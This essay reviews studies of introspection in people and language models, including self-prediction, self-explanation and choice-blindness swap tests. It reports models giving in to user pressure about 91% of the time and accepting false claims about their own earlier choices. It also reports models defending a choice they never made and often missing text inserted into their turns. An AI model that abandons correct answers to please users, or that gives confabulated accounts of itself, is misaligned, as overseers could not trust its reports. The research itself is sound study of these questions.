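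Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested decisions of that kind in five studies with 1,144 people in total. Each "decider" chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described the options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes. Deciders had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, deciders rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale.

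The researchers then estimated the weights each person had actually used. In the textbook model of such choices, the value of an option is a weighted sum,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each *x* is the option's score on one attribute and each *w* is how much the chooser cares about it. A computer searches for the weights that best predict the 100 choices. Someone who keeps taking the smaller home on the quieter street will get a large weight for quiet. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody chooses this way, but the model fitted only 40% of these deciders best. The rest took shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting only which option was better on each attribute. The researchers fitted those methods too.

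The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two versions of the homes task and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes went by one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding people who used a single attribute lowers the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were less accurate in reporting which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17% for random guessing.

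These results don't demonstrate privileged access, so the researchers also recruited observers. Each observer saw all of one decider's choices and estimated that person's weights. Only the observers were offered a cash bonus for accuracy, but the deciders' correlations were still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers' correlations were therefore about 0.63 and 0.32, which means a stranger could recover most of what deciders knew about their choices of homes. The deciders' lead was larger for films, where they were less accurate.

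The researchers calculated the "true" weights from the choices alone, and the observers saw the same choices. An observer who had run the same software would have matched the fitted weights exactly. The observers therefore had the information but no practical way to extract it by eye, while the deciders had some better route to it. This is still privileged access for the purpose of deciding whom to ask, but the result depends on how much effort the observer is allowed to put in.

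Deciders may know their own weights better than observers do for reasons other than introspection. Someone from Manhattan might know that they tolerate small homes better than most people do, and report a low weight for size on that basis. To check for this, Morris and colleagues tested whether observers who were demographically similar to their decider did better than other observers, and whether deciders with more experience of choosing homes or films were more accurate. Neither was the case. They conclude that introspection is plausible but not established. Carruthers would add inner speech as another possible source of this knowledge. Over 100 choices, a decider may have thought "not another busy road" a dozen times.

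The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to forecast the average correlation, which turned out to be higher than most of them expected. The mean forecast was 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average forecast of 0.32. The same experts predicted almost exactly how many people would identify their whole method.

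Other recent results seem closer to the forecast. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had people choose 14 times among three hypothetical high schools described on seven attributes, including graduation rate and test scores. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights inferred from their choices ranged from only 0.34 to 0.54. Part of the reason these correlations are low is that 14 choices give a noisy estimate of the weights. In the first study, simulated people with perfect knowledge of their own weights reached a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the real participants.

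The two teams also calculated their correlations differently. Morris and colleagues correlated across attributes within each person, so common knowledge, such as the fact that everybody cares more about rent than about light fittings, can inflate their result. Cash and Oppenheimer avoided this by correlating across people for each attribute, which measures only how well people know the ways they differ from others. The possible inflation is another reason to rely on the lead over observers, who had the same common knowledge, instead of on the 0.80.

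The older sceptics' narrower claim, that people often don't know where their impressions come from, still stands, but their general claim that people lack insight into their own decision processes does not, at least for this kind of choice. Participants in the homes task saw every relevant attribute in a labelled table and were then asked about those attributes. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no such table, and one would not have listed an item's place in the row. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to notice when nobody spells them out, and that people may not want to see some of them, such as social bias. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits they measured, including how introspective people said they were, explained the differences.

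### The same test on a language model

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart with language models to the human study, and the two share an author, Adam Morris. It builds on work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Those reports could come from ordinary text, because books and web pages connect risky choices with the word "risk-seeking". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models preferences that no one could predict from text.

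The method is much the same as the one Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau later used for Gregor Samsa's choice of washing machine. Here there were 100 characters, including Macbeth, who chose between condos. The weights were random, from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned the preferences from 5,000 example choices. The training worked, since on new pairs of options the weights behind the models' choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87.

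Next, in separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making Macbeth's choice and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the same models without the training correlated with these weights at 0.10 and −0.01. In a second experiment, the researchers showed the trained models correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

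| | Morris and colleagues | Plunkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | People's own tastes | Random numbers, taught through example choices |
| Attributes | Nine | Five |
| Choices behind each estimate | 100 per person | 50 per character |
| Memory of the choices when reporting | Yes, people had just made them | None in the conversation |
| Used against reported weights | 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57 | 0.54 and 0.50, then 0.74 and 0.75 after training on reports |
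| How the correlation works | Within each person, then averaged | Over all characters together |
| Who stands in for the stranger | A paid observer who saw every choice | The model before training, which saw none |
| The stranger's correlation | About 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films | 0.10 and −0.01 |

The last two rows matter most. An untrained model is a good control for common sense, since it shows that nobody could guess Macbeth's taste in ceilings from general knowledge, but it is a poor control for inference from evidence because it has none. The human observers saw all 100 choices and guessed fairly well. A fair equivalent would be a second model that had seen the 5,000 examples, but training it on them would give it the same preferences and make it another subject. Putting the examples in its prompt would give it evidence in a form that the first model does not have when it reports.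 The same 5,000 examples both form the model's preferences and reveal them to an observer, whereas in people the experiences that form a taste are mostly separate from the choices that reveal it.

Plunkett and colleagues compare their 0.74 and 0.75 with the roughly 0.80 found in people, but this comparison is loose. Random weights can be positive or negative, so reports can correlate strongly with them just by getting the direction right. For weights spread evenly between −100 and +100, reports of only "for" or "against" would correlate with the true weights at 0.87 if they were always right, and at 0.54 if they were right about 81% of the time. So a correlation of 0.54 is compatible with quite coarse knowledge, and does not by itself show that the models know *how much* they weigh each attribute.

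In the third experiment, the researchers gave the models 100 new characters for whom they had no trained preferences, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reports about the old characters improved reports about the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model, so the models had not simply memorised correct reports. They may have learned to use the answer scale better, or to base their reports on whatever drives their choices. The researchers take no position on whether any of this is introspection. They point out that training on choices might also create a tendency to give matching reports as a side effect, without introspection at the time of the report.

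### Predicting one's own answers

A second model can serve as a real observer if the question is about what the first model will *say*. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) asked models hypothetical questions about their own outputs. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its response would be if it were told to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model would say "Togo" when asked directly, the right answer is "o". The models also had to predict whether their output would be an even number, or whether they would choose the option that brings in more money. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

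Without training on this task, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers therefore trained each model on up to 30,000 correct answers about its own behaviour, trained other models on the same number of answers about the same target, and tested them all on new kinds of task. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the lead cannot be due simply to one model being more capable. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2%. When GPT-3.5 was the model being predicted, the lead shrank to 0.8 points.

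Two further results support the claim that the models use private information. If a model would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict "a" as the second letter with 70% confidence. Although the self-trained models' training data contained only the most likely answer, they came noticeably closer to this standard than cross-trained models did. In the second result, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by retraining it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new information about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

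The main objection is that a model could do all of this by self-simulation. It could internally work out what it would answer, "Togo", and then read off the second letter. People can name the last letter of their favourite colour in the same way, without any insight into how they came to like that colour. Plunkett and colleagues raise this objection and call self-simulation "only a very specific and limited kind of introspection", because it gives access to outputs but not to the reasons behind them.

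Binder and colleagues themselves proposed self-simulation as the mechanism. They argue, in effect, that it still counts as introspection because the model can run the simulation from the inside, which an observer trained on its past answers cannot do. The findings on probabilities and changed behaviour are both consistent with self-simulation, since a model that computes its answer afresh would get both right. The models' failures are also consistent with it. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which would require simulating many words instead of one, and they were bad at spotting their own bias towards a user's opinions.

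Whether the reply succeeds depends on the definition of introspection. Song and colleagues require a model to do better than any third party with the same amount of computation. Someone with access to Llama can give it the list of countries and look at the second letter of its output, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict itself and is never wrong. Self-simulation therefore does not seem to count as introspection on that definition, although the same paper cites Binder's result as evidence for privileged access. The disagreement arises because Binder's observer can study only a record of the model's behavior, while Song's can run the model. Nobody can run another person in this way, so the human standard is hard to apply to models.

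Self-simulation also has limited practical use. In the planted-hint studies, it would help if a model could say what it would have answered without the hint, but a researcher can find this out by deleting the hint and asking again in a new conversation.

### When the observer is nearly a copy

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a second objection to Binder in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If Llama's predictions match Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o's do, the reason might be that the two models differ in their training data and tendencies. A better observer would be almost identical to the subject, so Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of one model that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

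Their first experiment was about grammar. For a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence a model finds more probable:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, and calculated a similar score, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its two possible answers. If model A has privileged access, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, B.

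The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. Once the researchers accounted for this similarity, models' answers did not match their own probabilities any better than they matched other models' probabilities. A second experiment had models choose between two ways of continuing a text, including random strings of words with no correct answer, and gave the same result. The match was also poor overall. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between models' answers and the probabilities they assigned never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

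Here too, the self-reports and the outside observer's guesses did about equally well, and both did poorly. This result conflicts less with Binder's than the titles of the two papers suggest, because Binder's models also failed before training, and Song and colleagues did not train any models in the grammar study. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently.

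If a model consults its own probabilities before it answers, a near-twin consulting its own nearly identical probabilities will give nearly the same answer, and the two will tie. Similarly, a person might predict their identical twin's restaurant order by deciding what they would order themselves, but their success wouldn't show that the twin lacks access to their own tastes. A lead over a near-twin would therefore be very strong evidence of privileged access, but a tie is only weak evidence against it. By contrast, Binder's observers, GPT-4o and Llama, are so different from the models they predict that almost any subject would beat them.

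Song and colleagues also ran the control on sampling temperature, the randomness setting that started the dispute about definitions. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Models judging each other's sentences did as well as the models that wrote them, and none did better than chance. This is good evidence that the models were judging the style of the text. It shows little about privileged access in general, because software applies the temperature after the network finishes its computation, so the network held no information about the setting.

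Another way to avoid the problem of similarity is to use an observer that isn't a language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples in the prompt to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so the labels were evidently predictable from the text, and the models' success was no evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues add that a test of introspection should also require a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another internal state. This requirement matters most for concept injection, in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, calls a year of concept injection results "fairly messy".

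Confidence is a harder case. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer. For example, a model that would say "Sydney" 19 times out of 20 when asked for the capital of Australia would be confident but wrong. An outside observer could discover this consistency by asking the question 20 times, but the model reports it in a single attempt. Unusually, this might satisfy the definition that limits the observer's computation, in which case the model would have privileged access to what it will say but not to whether it is true.

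### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe the computation that leads to an output, which is harder than predicting the output. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B, and other models served as observers. In the main task, the researchers took a feature of the target, meaning a direction in its activations that tends to respond to one kind of input, and fed it to an "explainer" model as if it were a word. The explainer had to describe what the feature responds to. For a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". Existing interpretability tools supplied the training answers. The researchers then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activations, which the explainers had not been trained on.

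| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features: match with the accepted description (0–100) | Whole activations: how well the description predicts them (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pre-trained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
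| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The researchers kept Llama-3.1-8B fixed and trained a separate copy to explain it. The copy did this better than the much larger 70-billion-parameter model, which the researchers count as privileged access, but Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor did just as well as the copy. The larger model stores information in longer lists of numbers, so the researchers used a converter to translate the smaller model's activations into its format. Training the converter beforehand to line up the two models' activations nearly tripled the larger model's score on whole activations. The copy's advantage therefore seems to come largely from sharing an internal format with the target, which related models also share. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a model is best explained by "itself and its variants".

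Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so explanations that were correct when training began may be out of date by the end. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used this drift as a test. The study trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about itself, such as how its answer would change if a hint were removed. The training answers described the original model's behaviour throughout. Training also penalised the model for drifting from that behaviour, but it drifted slightly anyway, so some of the explanations it had learned to give no longer matched its behaviour.

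In those cases the model described its current self 79% of the time in the test with hints, 82% in a test of whether its moral verdict on a Reddit post depended on who was telling the story, and 63% in a test of whether it would refuse a request if the user had a different role. The comparison resembles an outside-observer control in which the observer is an earlier version of the model. Guo and colleagues also checked that the new behaviour hadn't just become easier for any outside model to explain.

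They then looked for a shared mechanism by copying activations from one prompt into another, one position at a time. Copies that changed the model's answer also changed its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions. This is decent evidence that the explanation depends on the same computation as the answer, which Plunkett's design could not establish. But self-simulation would also produce this result, since a model can work out both answers and then say how they differ.

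The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty for drifting. The model's behaviour then moved further from the original model's, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. The correlation between effects on the answer and effects on the explanation was only 0.53. So unless developers keep a model's behaviour fairly stable, a model trained to explain itself may accurately describe how it used to behave rather than how it behaves now. Guo and colleagues think the result depends on how well the training answers still match the model's current behaviour, but one of their experiments, which varied the learning rate, is evidence against this being the full explanation.

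### What models know about their identity and ability

In all these studies, the observer has to work to match the subject's accuracy, but on some questions about a model, outsiders have a clear advantage. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them. The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their tier, such as the small Haiku or the large Opus for Claude.

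Models sometimes get even their family name wrong. The LessWrong post *some models don’t identify with their official name* reports that DeepSeek V3 says it is ChatGPT and Kimi K2.5 says it is Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt in Chinese. A model has to learn its name from text, and one trained on many conversations with ChatGPT may learn the wrong name, with no label in its activations to correct the mistake.

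Models also estimate their own ability poorly, which is more surprising because their performance does depend on what goes on inside them. Variengien asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, gave about the same estimate as the much smaller Haiku 5.5. Letting them search the web and write code to test themselves barely helped. When they did change their estimates, it was mostly because they worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must have been released later, which is how an outsider would reason. These are quick results from one blog post, but they fit the pattern in Yax's study, where models' ability to predict their answers was more general than their ability to predict whether those answers were correct.

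Variengien suspects that models' views of themselves come more from text about older AI systems than from their own behaviour, even though they were trained on millions of very hard tasks. If so, the models are describing a typical AI system from a year or two earlier, and anyone who has seen the latest benchmark scores could describe them more accurately. This would be the opposite of the mistake made by the Manhattanite who relies on knowing how they differ from other people.

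## Studies that swap a choice and ask the chooser to defend it

Researchers can show that an explanation is false without knowing the true one by asking people to explain a choice they didn't make. For example, someone picks photograph A, and an experimenter hands them photograph B and asks why they picked it. If they give a reason that applies only to B, it can't be the reason for their choice. People show choice blindness when they don't report that someone has secretly replaced their choice with the option they rejected. Despite the name, most of the experiments show only that people don't mention the swap, not that they don't notice it.

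### Faces on cards

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the experimenter held up two cards and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 trials, each photograph had a second card hidden behind it that showed the other face. The experimenter slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

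Participants reported only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting the swaps they mentioned afterwards raises this to at most 26%. They did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose than with two or five seconds. But even with unlimited time and two faces that didn't look much alike, they reported no more than 27% of swaps at the time.

Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found the explanations equally emotional, detailed and confident on swapped and normal trials. Some explanations fitted only the substituted face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted only the original, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to assign to either face.

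The pill and word-pair experiments showed differences between groups, whereas these studies tie each false reason to a particular person and choice. Johansson and colleagues also consider the more radical possibility that people may be confabulating about their real choices too, since their explanations of real and swapped choices look the same. But a true explanation can sound the same as a false one, so the similarity shows only that a listener can't tell them apart.

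### Moral attitudes and votes

The same group went on to swap moral attitudes, since few people care much about which of two strangers is prettier. In a 2012 survey, Lars Hall and colleagues reversed some of the participants' answers on contested issues. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants pointed out between 33% and 50% of the reversals at the time. When they didn't, they often defended the opposite of what they had just said. People therefore notice swaps more often when they have an opinion beforehand, but they still miss many of them.

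Evidence is mixed on whether such swaps affect how people vote. During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall's group asked people about 12 statements from party platforms, secretly reversed some of their answers, and found that voting intentions shifted. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues adapted the experiment to Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off and found no such shift (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017).

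In the face-to-face version, three trained magicians surveyed 56 people in Buenos Aires. While each participant filled in the questionnaire, the magician prepared a second copy with some answers reversed, and switched the two. Participants noticed 40% of the 131 reversed answers that they had to justify, and they attributed these to their own mistakes. The magician then added up the answers to show that the participant really sided with the candidate they opposed. Nobody who had named a candidate changed their vote. Some said their feelings about the other party ruled out switching, and others said the questions had missed what they really believed.

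An online version, which 3,106 people completed, gave much the same result. In the main group, the website reversed two of each person's answers and falsely claimed that an algorithm had shown they were closer to the rival candidate. In that group, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers it left unchanged. This difference could be due to chance.

The Swedish and Argentine results may both be right. Argentine politics was highly polarised, and the run-off was at most a week away, so most voters probably had firm loyalties that didn't depend on their views on 12 issues. The online reversal was also mild, because it moved every answer to just beyond the midpoint of the scale. The Argentine study is good evidence that a swapped opinion doesn't automatically change a vote, but it provides little evidence about undecided voters.

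### Forgetting, similar options and keeping quiet

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) tested the simplest explanation of choice blindness, that people forget what they chose. In the study, 88 people rated 20 faces on a ten-point scale for how sympathetic they looked. A computer then showed them their ratings, with three shifted by three points, and asked them to justify some of the ratings. Participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. Later, the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals. Participants remembered 46.2% of the altered ratings exactly, compared with 45.8% of the unaltered ones, and gave the false rating as their own less than 3% of the time.

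Participants still recalled their real ratings fairly accurately, but the false ratings had some effect. The average error was 0.53 points for altered ratings and 0.27 for unaltered ones, and it tended to be in the direction of the alteration. Sagana and colleagues could not rule out that participants had reconstructed their ratings by looking at the faces again. Memory seems less reliable for choices than for ratings. When Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom swapped the faces and abstract patterns people had chosen, people often later remembered the substitute as their choice.

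People may also miss the swap because the options look too similar. In the original experiment, the similarity of the faces made no difference to how often people noticed. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) also found no effect of similarity when 87 German teenagers chose between classroom chairs and then saw the one they had rejected. But only about nine of them reported the swap at the time, too few to detect any but a very large effect. More than half reported it when asked in a questionnaire afterwards.

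That gap suggests people may notice a swap, by some internal or bodily sign, without reporting it. This is called covert detection. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues looked for it in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first of two experiments, 41 people repeatedly chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. On eight of 30 trials, the screen showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before the participant explained the choice.

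Participants reported 56% of these swaps aloud. The researchers then explained the trick, showed them all the pairs, and asked which ones had involved a swap. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs. The ten participants who had never mentioned a swap identified an average of 6.7 of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who had reported only some of the swaps said they had suspected a wrong key press.

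The second experiment repeated the test with 23 people and black-and-white faces. Participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. They reported swaps between similarly attractive faces less often, so similarity does matter for some materials. In both experiments, pupils widened more on swapped trials than on normal ones, whether or not the participant reported the swap. Pupil size did not predict which swaps people would report.

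Wider pupils don't prove that participants were aware of a swap. An earlier eye-tracking study also found wider pupils on unreported swaps, but the researchers attributed this to mental effort and concluded that participants were unaware. Similarly, participants in the Argentine online study were less confident in reversed answers even when they accepted them. Rieznik and colleagues call this *unconscious* detection, although people may be less sure of any answer near the middle of a scale.

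The memory test is better evidence, but once participants know about the swaps, they can compare the picture they remember choosing with the one they remember seeing, and work out a swap they missed at the time. In the first experiment, 30 of the 41 people brought up the wrong pictures before the researchers revealed anything. That is harder to explain away, and many of them must have known about the swaps.

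The evidence for awareness is weaker with faces. Participants' pupils widened even on swaps they didn't report at the time or later, so they may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or may never have been aware of them. In the first experiment, the widening on such swaps was too small to be reliable, but there were only 16 usable trials.

The 87% of swaps that went unreported in 2005 doesn't measure how often people are unaware of their own choices. The real figure is unknown because the studies differ so much. Grassi's participants had five seconds to study each picture and could blame the computer for a swap, while Johansson's saw a card slide across the table and would have had to accuse the experimenter. A general eagerness to please doesn't seem to explain why people failed to report swaps, since the German teenagers' scores on a need-for-approval questionnaire were almost unrelated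 to whether they reported the swap. But the questionnaire couldn't identify those who noticed the wrong picture and thought it was part of the task.

Covert detection also weakens the evidence for confabulation. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew it wasn't the one they had chosen, they were playing along rather than confabulating, because people who confabulate believe what they say. Swap experiments are good evidence that people can produce a convincing reason for almost any option on request, but weaker evidence that they believe those reasons.

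### Fifty annotators and fifteen chatbots

Wu ran the swap on both people and language models, using pairs of chatbot answers. Paid annotators compare such pairs to produce the ratings used in post-training. Wu had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer, labeled as the worker's choice in the heading, and asked for a justification.

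The workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. One worker had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The worker praised this answer as specific and accurate, and cited the wrong description as a reason.

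Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% drew on the original and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Wu suggests that people who described the original answer may have detected the swap implicitly. They may instead have skipped the page and explained from memory the choice they had made seconds earlier. That would be an accurate introspective report, even though it counts as a failure to detect the swap. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had reported no swaps described them, which again looks like covert detection.

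Wu gave 200 pairs of answers to fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and several from DeepSeek, Meta and Google. Each model chose an answer and explained why. The next message congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims, but in one case it praised an answer as direct and relevant just after calling it unhelpful and repetitive.

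In another version, the models gave only a letter, "A" or "B", without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the swaps, up from 1.5%. Wu concludes that models detect the swap by shallow text matching rather than by monitoring themselves. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six caught nearly every swap in both versions. The letter was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 could have checked it. Written reasons may make it more awkward to agree with a false claim. Since the message asked for arguments for the other answer, a model that supplied them may also have been playing along, like Grassi's participants.

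Open pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition, the user correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This is not choice blindness, because the user described the model's choice accurately. It shows that a model can abandon a choice even when correctly reminded of it, so whether a model defends a choice is a poor measure of whether it can identify what it chose.

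Wu's last experiment tested how swapped preferences would affect training. He reversed some of the labels marking which answer people preferred, then trained two small models to predict those preferences. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved. With 10% of them wrong, the usual accuracy measure fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers could easily miss the damage. But the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many real labels are wrong, because companies record the annotator's first click and nobody swaps it afterwards.

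### Why rereading an answer is different from remembering it

In a swap experiment, the experimenter takes away a person's original choice, so the person has to rely on memory. A model can usually spot a false claim about what it chose by reading its earlier answer in the transcript, as anyone else could, so a perfect score at this is not evidence of privileged access.

Researchers can make the task harder by rewriting the model's earlier answer, but this leaves no trace of the original choice, because the model computes its activations afresh from the edited text. At best, the model can detect that the answer is not one it would give.

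Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as one about indie versus blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the opposite option into the model's own turn. In the version closest to the swap used in human studies, they fabricated a complete earlier answer, and the user then asked for a final one.

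When asked whether anyone had inserted text into its turns, Claude Opus 4.5 reported an insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of insertion, and never flagged a genuine answer as inserted. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the false text, including in 28% of cases with a fabricated earlier answer. This resembles the annotators who described their original choice without reporting a swap, but the model can respond this way without noticing anything, by repeating a preference it still holds, such as one for indie games.

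Detection rates depend on how the researchers ask. Wang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning first, and with their strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Johansson did not ask participants during the task whether someone had tampered with their choices, so the human and model rates are not directly comparable.

| Subjects | What still recorded the original choice | Swaps that went unreported |
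|---|---|---|
| People, faces on cards (Johansson and colleagues) | Memory | 87% |
| People, photographs on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | Memory | 44% |
| People, chatbot answers (Wu) | Memory | 91% |
| Fifteen models, chatbot answers (Wu) | A letter and written reasons in the transcript | At most 1.5% for nine models, 4.1% to 33% for six |
| DeepSeek-R1, chatbot answers (Wu) | A letter in the transcript | 51.7% |
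| Claude Opus 4.5, rewritten turns (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing | 65% to 91%, when asked directly |

Even after its answer has been rewritten, a model may have something to compare the new text with. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) presents evidence that Llama-3.1-70B identifies inserted text by comparing it with an intended topic, which the model represents in its activations while reading the user's message. But the model derives this intention from the message, so the intention reflects what the model would say rather than what it said before.

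A model asked to defend a choice may never have made one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed a model ten options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no run contained a particular choice. If the model later names an option and explains why it was chosen, the explanation describes an event that never happened. But once the model had named an option, its later preference matched that option about 99% of the time.

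### How a past choice changes a later preference

People also come to prefer what they have chosen. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two as a gift, and rate the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, which people relieve by changing one of them. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns of the risks and, instead of quitting, is likely to question the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

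Chen and Risen (2010) showed that Brehm's result could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Researchers measure how far the two ratings move apart:

spread = (chosen after − chosen before) + (rejected before − rejected after)

Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a kettle at 6 each, partly by chance, when her usual ratings would be 7 for the toaster and 5 for the kettle. She will probably choose the toaster. If she then rates them closer to her usual ratings, say 7 and 5, the spread between the ratings grows from 0 to 2, although she likes both products as much as before. Her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings did not capture. Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate the items twice *before* choosing. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which cannot have caused the movement. So a spread shows that choosing changed a preference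 only if it is larger than the spread in this control.

In swap experiments, people are led to believe they chose a face they had rejected. If they come to like that face, their original preference can't be the explanation. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 17% of swaps at the time. Afterwards, the participants rated every face. The researchers standardised each person's ratings and calculated how much higher the originally chosen face scored than the rejected one.

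| | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a face and explained the choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Chose a face only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
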